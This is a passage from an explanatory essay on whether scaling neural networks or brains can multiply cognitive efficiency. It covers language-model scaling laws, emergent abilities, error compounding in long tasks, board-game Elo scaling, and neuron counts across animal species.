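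The larger network must also learn its skills from training text. The rarest skill it has room for is 10^(9 × 1.34) times rarer than the rarest in the original network, so it needs about a trillion times as much text for that skill to appear equally often. If the developers have only a billion times the compute and divide it well between network size and data, the number of skills grows about 7,000-fold. Each token then also takes about 7,000 times as much compute, so the number of skills per operation stays the same. Even if every skill counts equally, however rare it is, a larger network of this kind is no more efficient at thinking. It could become more efficient only if it used just the parameters for the skills each token required and left most of the others idle.

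By the same reasoning, if a network must encounter a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, the data exponent should be *a*/(1 + *a*), which is always smaller than the size exponent, *a*. For *a* = 0.34 it is 0.25. The published Chinchilla fit has a data exponent of 0.28, which is reasonably close, but in Besiroglu's refit the data exponent is larger than the size exponent. The scaling experiments therefore neither confirm nor exclude the model.

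Loss weights each skill by how often it is needed to predict text, so a rare but valuable skill, such as noticing a flaw in a proof, hardly affects it. Rare skills matter much more in long tasks. Suppose a task has 1,000 steps, each requiring one skill drawn at random with the frequencies above, and a network fails the task if it lacks any of them. A network with the million most common skills lacks the required skill in 0.76% of steps and completes about one task in 2,000. A thousandfold increase in skills raises the completion rate to 49%, and a further millionfold increase raises it to 99%.

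### Predicting the exponent from text

These theories leave *d* or *a* to be fitted afterwards. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, calculated the data exponent from two properties of the text itself. One is how quickly the next token becomes more predictable as a reader sees more of the preceding text. The remaining uncertainty falls as n^−γ, where *n* is the number of preceding tokens. The other is how quickly the correlation between two tokens weakens with the distance between them, which they described as n^−β. (This β is a different quantity from the one in the Chinchilla formula.)

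In a training set of P tokens, spurious correlations have a typical size proportional to P^(−1/2). The network can learn a real correlation only if it exceeds this noise, so it can use context only up to a distance proportional to P^(1/2β). Cagnetta and colleagues assumed that the network quickly learns to use everything within that distance. The reducible loss then comes from the context beyond it, and falls as P^(−γ/2β).

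On TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by language models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives a predicted exponent of 0.185. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed with the losses of networks they trained from scratch, without being adjusted to fit them. In both collections, doubling the usable context takes between three and four times as much text.

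This is stronger support than a curve fitted to known results, but it covers a small range. Even the largest training sets let the networks use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas leading models process more than 100,000. In the Wikipedia text, the correlations also follow a different trend beyond about 32 tokens. The exponent could therefore change well before the data have grown a billionfold.

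Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, questioned whether scaling laws require power laws in the data. They built a random network of about 8,000 points joined by 50,000 links, and generated sequences by moving from point to point at random. Neither the links nor the sequences contained a power law. Small transformers trained to predict the next point still had a loss that fell as a power of their size (with an exponent of about 1.03) and of the amount of data, D (about 0.75). This is less surprising given that the task amounts to estimating a table of probabilities, since counting how often each move occurs already gives an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/D.

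Barkeshli and colleagues then trained networks on progressively simplified versions of English. The exponent for model size changed steadily as the language became simpler, while the exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5. The training data therefore affect the slope, even though a power law can arise when the data don't contain one.

### More features than dimensions

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a list of *m* numbers, where *m* is the width of the network. This list can hold *m* features at right angles to one another, so that none interferes with the rest. But a model has to represent more than 50,000 tokens, and many more abstract concepts, with a width of a few thousand at most, so it lets the features overlap, which researchers call superposition.

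Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied a small artificial network in which they could control the overlap. With little overlap, the network represented the most frequent features and ignored the others. Its loss was the total frequency of the ignored features, the same sum as in the quanta model, so it followed a power law only if the frequencies did. With strong overlap, the network represented every feature imperfectly, and the loss fell in proportion to 1/*m* for a wide range of frequency distributions. This happens because two random directions in *m* dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/*m*, so doubling the width halves the interference.

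Liu and colleagues found strong overlap in four families of openly available language models. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a fitted exponent for width of 0.91 ± 0.04 in such models, close to the predicted 1. It cautions that the measurements concern the final layer, which turns the model's internal numbers into predictions, and don't identify what drives the loss in the rest of the network.

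Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, combined this result with two others to propose that the exponents of present language models are fixed, whatever the details of the data. They added a penalty proportional to 1/depth to the one for limited width, because successive layers behave like many similar estimators whose errors average out. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) notes that this work did not explain why the layers behave alike, and looks for the cause in attention, the operation that lets a transformer combine information from different tokens. The third penalty, for limited training, falls as the inverse cube root of training time. Liu and Gore traced this to softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the predictions approach a sharply peaked answer, the corrections become very small and learning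 slows.

The number of parameters is roughly proportional to width squared times depth. If the network keeps its shape, multiplying the parameters by a billion makes it a thousand times wider and deeper, and the loss from limited size falls a thousandfold. When developers divide compute well between size and data, the reducible loss falls as the sixth root of compute. A billion times the compute then reduces it about 32-fold, which is between the 24-fold and 40-fold reductions given by the two Chinchilla fits. With compute divided this way, half the reducible loss comes from limited training, a third from limited width and a sixth from limited depth. Adding neurons and connections without more training can therefore remove at most half of the reducible loss.

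Liu and Gore expect near-term gains to come from smaller coefficients. Within the present class of models, a better design can lower the coefficient that multiplies the whole curve but doesn't change the exponents, much as Hestness and colleagues had observed. Because the curve is so shallow, halving the coefficient has the same effect as using 64 times the compute, and reducing it 32-fold would have the same effect as using a billion times the compute, although nothing in the theory shows that a 32-fold reduction is possible. Liu and Gore also suggest that closer study of the present class may lead to one with better exponents, but they don't know what other classes exist.

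Liu and Gore acknowledge that their proposal remains a hypothesis. It fits the losses of several model families, but they predict a data exponent of one third for any ordinary text, while Cagnetta and colleagues found less than 0.2 and Barkeshli and colleagues about 0.5. Those experiments used small networks and different training conditions, so their results may not apply to the largest models. The exponent makes a large difference, since a billion times the data would reduce the data penalty 19-fold with an exponent of 0.141, a thousandfold with one third and about 32,000-fold with 0.5.

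### Where the loss levels off

The theories agree more on why the loss stops falling than on how fast it falls. Unpredictability in the data sets a minimum loss, and so does increasing one resource while another stays fixed. For the second case, Bahri and colleagues derived that as a network becomes very wide for its training set, its loss approaches that of an infinitely wide network, and the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/width. Making the network a thousand times wider closes 99.9% of the gap, after which adding more connections makes almost no difference.

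If neither limit applies, a high intrinsic dimension makes the loss fall more slowly but also makes the power law last longer. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, the size of the largest network that still follows the power law grows exponentially with the dimension, and their experiments with teacher networks roughly confirmed this. They also described how the curve could bend if the data formed a shape like a pancake, wide in some directions and very thin in others. Small networks would improve by resolving the wide directions, but beyond some size only the thin ones would be left to resolve. The effective dimension would then rise and the curve would become shallower, even though the loss was still far from its floor.

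The supply of things to learn could also run out. In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) showed that if the shortest program that could generate the data has a finite length, the benefit of learning from the data is finite too, however much of it there is. Human text shows no sign of such a limit. The information that one stretch of text provides about the next keeps growing with the length of the stretches, approximately as the length to the power 0.8. This is evidence against an early plateau caused by a lack of structure, but it covers only the text lengths measured so far.

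### Search, chaos and hard problems

Another argument for diminishing returns concerns the problems rather than the networks. A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position, so looking *n* moves ahead means examining 35^n sequences. A billion is roughly 35^5.8, so a billion times the computation extends the search by only about six moves. A standard pruning method skips moves that can't affect the result. At best, it reduces the number of sequences to about its square root, so the same increase in computation extends the search by about twelve moves.

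Forecasting has a similar limit. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so a forecast's range grows only with the logarithm of its initial precision. If errors double every two days, a billion times the initial precision extends the forecast by thirty doublings, or sixty days. A billion times the computation extends it by even less. Halving both the grid spacing and the time step of a three-dimensional simulation takes sixteen times the computation, so a billionfold increase allows between seven and eight halvings. If the error is proportional to the spacing, the forecast gains about fifteen days, and only if the measurements are precise enough to match.

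The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that the method stays the same. A player who has learned to recognise the three most promising moves in each position can look twelve moves ahead by examining about 530,000 sequences instead of 3 × 10¹⁸, which is about six trillion times fewer. Even if judging each position takes a million times as much computation as before, the player still does millions of times less computation overall. However, the player will sometimes discard the best move. In this example, the gain in efficiency comes from better judgement, and more neurons help only insofar as they improve it.

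Chaos reduces how much learning can improve a forecast, because no amount of intelligence can replace missing measurements. But many goals don't require a detailed long-range forecast. A pilot in turbulence only needs to predict the next few seconds and keep correcting course, and a climate forecast can give a season's average rainfall without predicting each day's weather.

Most theorems about hard problems describe the worst case, so they are also a weaker guide to practice than they seem. No known algorithm for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of finding true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of conditions, avoids exponential time in the worst case. Programs nevertheless solve industrial examples with hundreds of thousands of variables, because they can exploit the structure of those examples. Cryptographers try to construct problems without such structure. If guessing is the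 only way to find a secret key, an attacker with a billion times the computation can find keys about thirty bits longer, so adding thirty bits to the key cancels the gain.

Some limits also rest on unproved assumptions, and a few of these assumptions have turned out to be false. The mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov conjectured that no method could multiply two *n*-digit numbers in fewer than about *n*² steps, which is what the method taught in schools takes. In 1960 Anatoly Karatsuba, then a student, found a method that takes only about *n*^1.585. For thousand-digit numbers, that cuts the work about 18-fold, ignoring the new method's overhead. A billionfold reduction from this method, however, would require numbers with about 5 × 10²¹ digits.

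### When brute force replaces learning

The trade-off between learning and search can be stated exactly when a computer can check whether an answer is right, as it can for a formal proof or a program with tests. The theorists Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff showed that a general solver takes at most 2^ℓ times as long on any such problem as the best specialised program, where ℓ is the length of that program in bits. In effect, the solver tries programs until one works. For a program of 1,000 bits, the length of about 125 characters of text, the factor is around 10³⁰¹.

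Learning reduces this factor. Achille and Soatto proved that the greatest possible speed-up from past data is 2^I, where I is the number of bits the data contain about the solution. Each relevant bit halves the search, so ten bits make it about a thousand times faster and thirty bits about a billion times faster. A billionfold gain in efficiency is therefore quite possible, but only relative to a solver that lacked those thirty bits. A solver that already has most of the relevant information has little search left to cut and still needs time to carry out the solution.

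Achille and Soatto's theorem also implies that a system with unlimited time can achieve a perfect score by brute force, without learning anything from the data. A chess program, for example, could search every possible game. They therefore expect that as networks grow and are given more time, the amount a network must learn will first rise and then fall. They call the last stage the "savant" regime, in which the system gives excellent answers through exhaustive search rather than insight.

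The theorem gives the minimum a system must learn to succeed, and training may well teach it more. The theorem applies only to tasks with a reliable check. For many problems, the savant regime is far out of reach. Forty moves by each side in chess allow about 10¹²³ sequences, so any real machine that plays well must rely on something other than exhaustive search. But if a solver is only thirty bits short of an answer, a billion attempts can make up for the missing information.

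Size and accuracy are therefore poor measures of intelligence by themselves. The number of parameters limits how much a network can store but doesn't measure how much useful information it has learned, and a high score may come from knowledge or from many attempts. Achille and Soatto propose measuring success per unit of time or compute instead, which is a form of cognitive efficiency. A fair comparison on that measure gives a large and a small network the same compute for each problem, so the small one can make more attempts.

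## What lower error buys in ability

A large model's abilities, such as arithmetic, translation or programming, are harder to forecast than its loss, and for some years many seemed to appear without warning.

### Sudden abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and they collected dozens of examples. GPT-3-type models could hardly add or subtract three-digit numbers until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores jumped. On a set of exams in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10²² operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as much did far better.

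One of their examples supports the scaling hypothesis quite directly. GPT-3 performed at chance level on Word in Context, which tests whether a model can tell different senses of a word apart. Its developers suspected that the cause was the network's design or its training task. Google's PaLM, trained with about eight times as much compute as GPT-3, later did better than chance without the changes they had suggested.

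In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that most of the sudden jumps in ability came from how the tests were scored. Suppose a model gets each digit of a five-digit answer right with probability *p*, which rises gradually as the network grows. If only a fully correct answer earns credit, the score is *p*⁵, which is 3% when *p* is 50%, 33% when it is 80% and 77% when it is 95%. The score stays close to zero for a long time and then rises sharply, while the average number of wrong digits falls steadily from 2.5 to 1 to 0.25.

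Schaeffer and colleagues checked this with the GPT-3 family on multiplication and addition. When they scored the same answers by how far each was from the correct one, the jumps disappeared. When they used a larger set of problems, they also found that the small models got a few answers exactly right. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

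Some jumps in ability remain even under continuous scoring. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) followed models through training on two sets of exams and recorded the probability the models gave to the correct option. This probability began to rise only once the loss had fallen below a certain level.

Even a jump that comes from the scoring can matter in practice. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, so a user who needs correct sums sees a useless tool become a useful one. The rescoring shows that such a change doesn't require anything abrupt inside the network. It doesn't solve the forecasting problem, though. Wei and colleagues had already noticed that the loss on six emergent tasks improved in models whose scores were still near chance, but they could not use this to predict when the scores would rise.

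### Predicting test scores from loss

Researchers have since tried to find a general rule for converting loss into test scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found a smooth, predictable relationship in only 18 of them. In the others, scores jumped, fluctuated, showed no trend or got worse as loss fell.

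The choice of text for measuring loss also mattered. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on program code instead of web pages, a different training collection seemed better on a test of answering questions in conversation. Some of the irregularity came from the experiments themselves. For example, one task showed no trend among models with similar losses, but a clearer trend appeared over a wider range of losses.

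At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, got more regular results by skipping the loss and predicting scores directly from training compute. They kept the mix of data and the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, and fitted this formula to twelve common tests:

−log Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers, adjusted for guessing, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between tests. When Q is close to 1, −log Q is almost equal to the error rate, so the formula implies that each tenfold increase in compute cuts the remaining errors by the same factor. Krajewski and colleagues fitted the formula to smaller runs and used it to predict the scores of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The predictions were off by about two percentage points on average, which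 is accurate enough to help plan the next model, but a factor of 6.7 is far smaller than a billion.

Average loss also hides useful information. Two models can have the same average when one is mediocre everywhere and the other is excellent at most words and terrible at a few. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to forecast a model's scores on 66 tasks from the early part of its training. The network used the probabilities that the model gave to 256,000 separate words, and its forecasts were off by 2.0 percentage points on average. The usual curve based on average loss was off by 3.6 points, even though they had given it the true future loss.

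Average loss is an especially poor guide to reasoning ability when the models come from different developers. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) ranked 18 reasoning models by their loss on ordinary web text. The correlation between this ranking and their results on six hard tests was only 0.36, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Ranking the models instead by a combination of measures of how well they predicted the steps of worked solutions to the test problems raised the correlation to 0.81.

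These findings are easier to reconcile if the training data stay the same. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data to the same loss have the same abilities, even if they differ in size and architecture. This holds even for abilities that nobody could have predicted from the loss. Within one series of models, then, a lower loss is a good sign that abilities have changed, but it doesn't show which ones or by how much.

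### The last fractions of a bit

Branwen argues that the last reductions in loss require the most intelligence, which would explain why average loss conceals so much. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, he compared predicting text with everyday behaviour. Almost everyone can pick up a cup or walk down stairs, so people differ mainly in rare decisions, and a single bad one among millions can put someone in prison. A small average improvement matters a great deal if it falls on those decisions.

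The same can happen in text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on a difficult inference, and a better model gives the right token a probability of 90% instead of 1%. The loss on that token falls by 4.5 nats, but the average loss falls by only 0.00045 nats, about 0.2% of Chinchilla's reducible loss. A model could lower its average loss as much by learning more usernames, so a small reduction in loss isn't evidence of better reasoning.

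Researchers could test Branwen's argument by training models of several sizes on the same data and separately measuring the loss on tokens that people had marked in advance as requiring reasoning. If he is right, these tokens should account for a growing share of the improvement as the loss approaches its floor. Equal reductions in loss should also bring larger and larger gains on reasoning tests. If the late reductions came mainly from rare names and facts while reasoning scores barely moved, the argument would fail.

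Patel and colleagues offer some indirect support. In most of their comparisons, the best single predictor was how often a model's first choice matched the worked solution on rare tokens. This suggests that reasoning ability shows up at a few places in a text, but it doesn't show that models learn those places last.

### Small errors in long tasks

A long task magnifies small differences in error far more than a five-digit sum does. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from a simple calculation. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single mistake ruins the task, it completes *H* steps with probability *s* = p^H. Solving for the number of steps gives

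H = ln(s)/ln(p)

The number of steps a model can complete with an even chance of success is about 0.69/*e*, where *e* is the error rate per step. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.1% raises this number from 69 to 693. On a test of single steps, the same improvement raises the score from 99% to 99.9%, which looks like progress is running out. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests therefore understate the value of further scaling, since people are often paid for completing long tasks.

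The formula gives less reason to expect a billionfold gain, because a task a billion times longer needs an error rate a billion times lower. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, a billion times the training compute would make tasks only 24 to 40 times longer under the two Chinchilla fits. The length of task a model can finish also depends heavily on how reliable it has to be. At an error rate of 0.1% per step, a model has an even chance of finishing 693 steps but can finish only about 10 with 99% reliability.

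To measure this directly, Sinha and colleagues used a task that needs no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave each model a list of words paired with numbers. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Almost all the models got the first step right. But without written reasoning, even the best model in the main comparison, which had 32 billion parameters, was still correct less than half the time after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for considerably more turns than smaller ones, although the smaller ones could also do each individual step.

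The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant, but in the experiment it rose as the task went on. Suppose it is 0.01% at the first step, 0.02% at the second, and so on. The model then has an even chance of finishing about 117 steps, compared with 6,900 if the rate stayed at 0.01%. The length of task it can finish then grows only as the square root of the reduction in error, so a billionfold reduction lets it finish tasks about 32,000 times longer.

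Part of the increase came from the models' own mistakes. When Sinha and colleagues inserted wrong totals into the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later, perhaps because they had learned to continue a text the way it began. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion parameters, but not in models trained to reason before answering. In this case, a change in training solved a problem that greater size had not.

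Long tasks can also be easier than the formula predicts when errors aren't independent. If a model makes no mistakes on half of its tasks and gets 2% of the steps wrong on the other half, its average error rate is 1%. At that rate, the formula predicts an even chance of success at 69 steps, but this model completes at least half of its tasks at any length.

Correcting mistakes has the largest effect. If a check catches 90% of errors and the model then redoes those steps correctly, the error rate falls to a tenth of what it was, so tasks can be ten times longer. If each further check caught 90% of the errors that the previous ones had missed, nine checks would reduce the error rate a billionfold. This would take about ten times the compute if each check used as much as the step itself, and no scaling law predicts nearly as large a reduction from that increase.

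The weak point is the assumption that each check catches errors the others miss. If 1% of errors escape every check, adding more checks can lengthen the tasks a network can complete by at most a factor of a hundred. Repeated answers from one network probably share many of the same errors, which may be why Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting among them helped only slightly. A proof checker or a set of program tests works differently and can catch mistakes that the network would keep missing. The possible gain in task length therefore depends as much on the available checks as on the size of the network.

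### Winning odds in board games

Board games provide the evidence most favourable to a billionfold gain. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which two players compete to connect opposite sides of a board. The networks learned by playing against themselves, using DeepMind's AlphaZero method. Jones rated them on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

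Between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training compute added about 500 Elo points. Jones summarised this as a rule that a player with twice its opponent's compute wins about two thirds of the games. Progress was smooth, with no jumps that might have marked the discovery of a key idea.

Playing strength also rises with the number of parameters. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, build on their own finding from 2022 that winning odds in Connect Four and Pentago grow as a power of network size. Gros (2025), in *From generative AI to the brain*, gives a simple approximation for two fully trained players, A and B:

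P_A/(P_A + P_B) ≈ N_A/(N_A + N_B)

P is playing strength and N is the number of parameters. The left side is A's chance of winning, so a network ten times larger than its opponent wins about ten games out of eleven. If the rule held without limit, a network a billion times larger would be favored by a billion to one, a lead of 3,600 Elo points.

In this one sense, adding connections could produce a billionfold gain, but whether efficiency improves depends on the compute required. A network a billion times larger needs about a billion times as much compute to evaluate each position, so strength per operation during play stays the same. According to Gros, training compute grows as the square of network size, so strength per training operation falls by a factor of a billion. Jones's results are more favourable. At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, a billion times the compute would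 give a lead of 4,500 points, or odds of about 180 billion to one. Measured by those odds, strength per training operation would rise about 180-fold.

However, neither rule can hold for that long in these games, because play can't improve once it is perfect. On a 9 × 9 Hex board, Jones's program reached perfect play after about three hours of training on one graphics card, so a billion times the compute would have added nothing. A larger board leaves more room for improvement, but perfect play takes about seven times as much compute for each extra row and column. If that trend continued, a billion times the compute would extend perfect play from a 9 × 9 board to a 19 × 19 board.

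Larger networks don't always play better even below that ceiling. In Oware and checkers, Neumann and Gros found that playing strength rose with size up to a point and then fell. Both games tend to converge on a fairly small set of endings, so the same late positions recur often in the training data. The largest networks got better at predicting the outcome of these positions but worse at the early positions, which matter more for winning. The Oware networks had not reached perfect play, since players trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

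Winning odds also exaggerate how much better the play is. Jones compared his two-thirds rule to a contest in which each player draws as many random numbers as its compute allows, and the highest number wins. If the numbers lie between 0 and 1, a player with one draw averages 0.5, while a player with a billion draws almost always gets very nearly 1. The second player wins a billion games for every one it loses, even though its number is only about twice as high on average.

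For work, how well a program performs usually matters more than whether it outperforms a rival. A program that designs slightly better bridges than its rival might win every competition between them, but the bridges would still be only slightly better. Even in games, the benefit of a larger lead soon runs out. A player that already wins 99% of its games against an opponent can win at most one more game in a hundred.

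### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

AlphaZero learns entirely from winning and losing, and language models now also go through a stage of reinforcement learning. In September 2024 OpenAI published two charts for o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. One plotted o1's accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong high-school students, against the compute used in training, and the other plotted it against the compute used for thinking. In both charts, accuracy rose roughly in a straight line as compute increased on a logarithmic scale.

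In his essay for Forethought, Ord read the charts as evidence of steeply diminishing returns, because each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute by the same factor. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 percentage points, the next 20 points require another tenfold increase. The line must also flatten eventually because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but that may not mean the method has reached its limit.

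Jones's experiments show how hard it is to tell these limits apart. During training, each network's rating rose in an S-shaped curve from near random play to a plateau. But the best rating at each level of compute kept improving as compute increased, until it reached perfect play. A plateau in one run may therefore mean that the network has learned all it can, while a larger one would continue to improve.

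Jones also varied how many positions trained networks searched before each move, from 1 to 512, and their ratings again followed an S-shaped curve. Training and search could replace each other. A player with ten times the training compute needed only about a fifteenth of the search to play equally well, until the search was down to a single position.

This exchange can improve efficiency. Cutting the search from 512 positions to one takes about 200 times as much training, but each move then takes 1/512 as much computation, if the network stays the same size. Once the player has made enough moves, the savings exceed the extra computation used in training. The search can't shrink below one position, so the gain in this example stops at 512-fold.

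Another way to use more compute is to let a model try a problem several times. If a model solves a programming problem in 1% of attempts, 69 independent attempts give it an even chance of at least one success. Across a whole test, the returns diminish faster than this suggests. Krajewski and colleagues found that the negative logarithm of the success rate fell only as a power of the number of attempts. Neumann and Gros mention one explanation, which is that problems vary greatly in difficulty, so after the easy ones are solved, most of the rest have a very low chance of success on each attempt.

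Krajewski and colleagues also found that extra attempts helped more when the model had received more training, so training compute and inference compute partly reinforce each other. However, a person or a program has to recognise the successful attempt.

In Sinha and colleagues' running-total task, longer reasoning helped far more than repeated answers. Without writing out its reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not do more than six additions in a single turn. DeepSeek-R1, a version trained by reinforcement learning to reason first, did more than a hundred. GPT-5, the best model they tested in 2025, reached 2,176 additions with at least 80% accuracy. If its errors were independent, it made about one error per 10,000 additions.

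R1 gained capability over V3 without a larger network, but it wrote many more tokens for each answer, and each token used compute. For two or three additions, which V3 could already do, the extra reasoning mostly lowers efficiency.

### The same improvement on different measures

Suppose a new model makes one mistake in a thousand steps where the old one made one in a hundred, and both use the same compute per step. Assuming independent errors and no corrections, the improvement looks very different from one measure to the next:

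| Measure | Old model | New model | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps done correctly | 99% | 99.9% | 0.9% |
| Task length with an even chance of success | 69 steps | 693 steps | 10-fold |
| 100-step tasks completed | 37% | 90% | 2.5-fold |
| 1,000-step tasks completed | 0.004% | 37% | 8,500-fold |
| 2,300-step tasks completed | 1 in 11 billion | 1 in 10 | 1.1 billion-fold |

If cognitive efficiency is defined as tasks completed per unit of compute, which is a legitimate definition, the last row shows a billionfold gain. That gain comes from only a tenfold reduction in errors, but it depends on the chosen length of the task. The same reduction would give a trillionfold gain on a longer task and almost none on a shorter one.

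The gain also depends on how people use the old model. If they can check each step and have the model redo the ones it got wrong, the old model needs about 2,323 attempts at single steps to finish the 2,300-step task. The new model needs about 2,302, so its advantage shrinks from a billionfold to less than 1%.

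## What brains show about adding neurons

Animal brains offer a separate test of whether adding neurons adds ability. A mouse has 70 to 100 million neurons and a human has about 86 billion, so neuron counts vary roughly a thousandfold among mammals alone. The comparison is much less controlled than a training experiment because species also differ in their bodies, senses, wiring and ways of life.

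### Counting neurons

Brain weight alone is a poor guide to intelligence. A cow's brain weighs over a hundred times as much as a mouse's, but Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence* notes that cows aren't any smarter. Biologists long corrected for body size with the encephalization quotient, which divides an animal's brain mass by the mass expected for its body size. Mammal brains grow roughly as the ¾ power of body mass, so a mammal 16 times as heavy as another should have a brain 8 times as heavy. Humans have a quotient of 7.5, the highest of any species. But capuchin monkeys have a higher quotient than great apes, even though great apes behave more flexibly.

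The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel counts neurons instead. Her team grinds preserved brain tissue in detergent until only the cell nuclei remain intact, floating in liquid. They stain the nuclei and stir the liquid to spread them evenly, so it doesn't matter that some parts of a brain are more densely packed than others. They then count the nuclei in a few tiny samples under a microscope and multiply up to the full volume. An antibody that attaches to most neurons but not to other cells shows what share of the nuclei came from neurons.

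These counts show why brain weight is a misleading measure of neuron number. *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale* (Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues, 2025) reports that brain mass grows as the number of neurons to the power 1.13 in primates and 1.29 in other mammals. Ten times the neurons therefore takes about 13 times the brain mass in a primate and about 20 times in other mammals, whose neurons are larger in species with larger brains. A rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain of about 45 kilograms. *The Human Brain in Numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, 2009) describes the human brain as a scaled-up primate brain, with the mass expected for its number of neurons.

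The usual figure of 86 billion neurons in the human brain is less certain than its wide use suggests. *Eighty-six billion and counting* (Goriely, 2024) traced it to four brains, all from men, which support an average anywhere between 73 and 99 billion. A second team used the same method on the brains of five elderly women and found an average of 67 billion. For the cerebral cortex, the folded outer layer involved in reasoning and planning, the usual figure is 16 billion, but *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. These uncertainties matter little when comparing a human with a mouse, but more when two species' neuron counts differ by a factor of two.

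### Elephants and whales

Animals with larger brains than ours are an obvious problem for the idea that the number of neurons determines ability. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in the brain of one African elephant, three times the human number. But 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex weighed more than twice as much as a human's but had only 5.6 billion neurons, about a third as many. The extra neurons in the cerebellum may be involved in using the trunk or in communicating by very low sounds.

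The team had previously proposed that ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex and cerebellum combined. The elephant is a counterexample, so they concluded that ability depends on the number in the cortex alone. They revised the hypothesis after seeing the result, but the number of connections independently supports the revision. In 2022 the machine-learning researcher Beren estimated that the human cortex has about 16 trillion connections, at a thousand per neuron. The cerebellum has over four times as many neurons but only 0.5 to 1 trillion connections, because most of its cells have about five each.

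Whales seemed to contradict even the revised hypothesis. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues estimated in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* (2014) that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex, nearly twice as many as humans. They examined ten animals, but counted only about 200 neurons in each and extrapolated from those.

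Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues tested a similar estimate of 12.8 billion cortical neurons for the minke whale and counted 3.2 billion. They attributed the difference to the earlier method's sampling frames, which they calculated were so small that a typical frame contained less than one neuron. The two methods roughly agreed on the number of other cells, which are far more common and easier to sample. This agreement makes the lower neuron count more credible, although it comes from half of one whale's brain and from a team whose hypothesis depended on the result. No one has recounted the pilot whale's neurons this way, but the pattern in related land animals suggests about 3 billion.

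### Small brains that do a great deal

Birds provide better evidence that neurons matter more than brain mass. *Birds have primate-like numbers of neurons in the forebrain* (2016) reported that parrots and songbirds have on average twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same mass. *Bird Brains Have Numerous Neurons* (Lewis, 2016) reported that, in the 28 species studied, parrots had up to 3.14 billion neurons in the part of the forebrain that handles complex learning, and songbirds up to 2.17 billion. Flight favours a light brain, and small, closely packed neurons also shorten the distances that signals travel.

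Slate Star Codex's *Neurons And Intelligence* describes a survey in which people rated how intelligent various animal behaviours were without knowing whether a bird or a primate had performed them. Their ratings put birds about level with primates that have similar numbers of neurons. Birds lack the layered cortex of mammals, so that layout doesn't seem necessary for intelligent behaviour.

On some tasks, birds do better than we would expect from their neuron counts. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* tested whether animals could avoid reaching straight for visible food when a barrier blocked the way. The birds did about as well as great apes. Crows and ravens are songbirds, so they probably have no more than about 2.2 billion forebrain neurons, against about 8 billion cortical neurons in a gorilla or orangutan. But holding back a movement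 is one of the less demanding forms of self-control, and a test this easy can fail to show differences between species that do well on it.

The largest comparison of this type, by MacLean and colleagues, tested 567 animals from 36 species. As *The comparative science of “self-control”* explains, one task tested whether an animal would reach around a transparent cylinder for food, and the other whether it would stop searching in a familiar hiding place after watching someone move the food. Brain volume predicted success better than anything else the team examined. But for the second task, *Self-control has a social role in primates, but not in other mammals* reports that only monkeys and apes scored above chance, and that the correlation with brain size was significant only in that group. *Short-term memory, attentional control and brain size in primates* found that memory scores across 41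 primate species rose with total brain size, but the encephalization quotient did not predict them.

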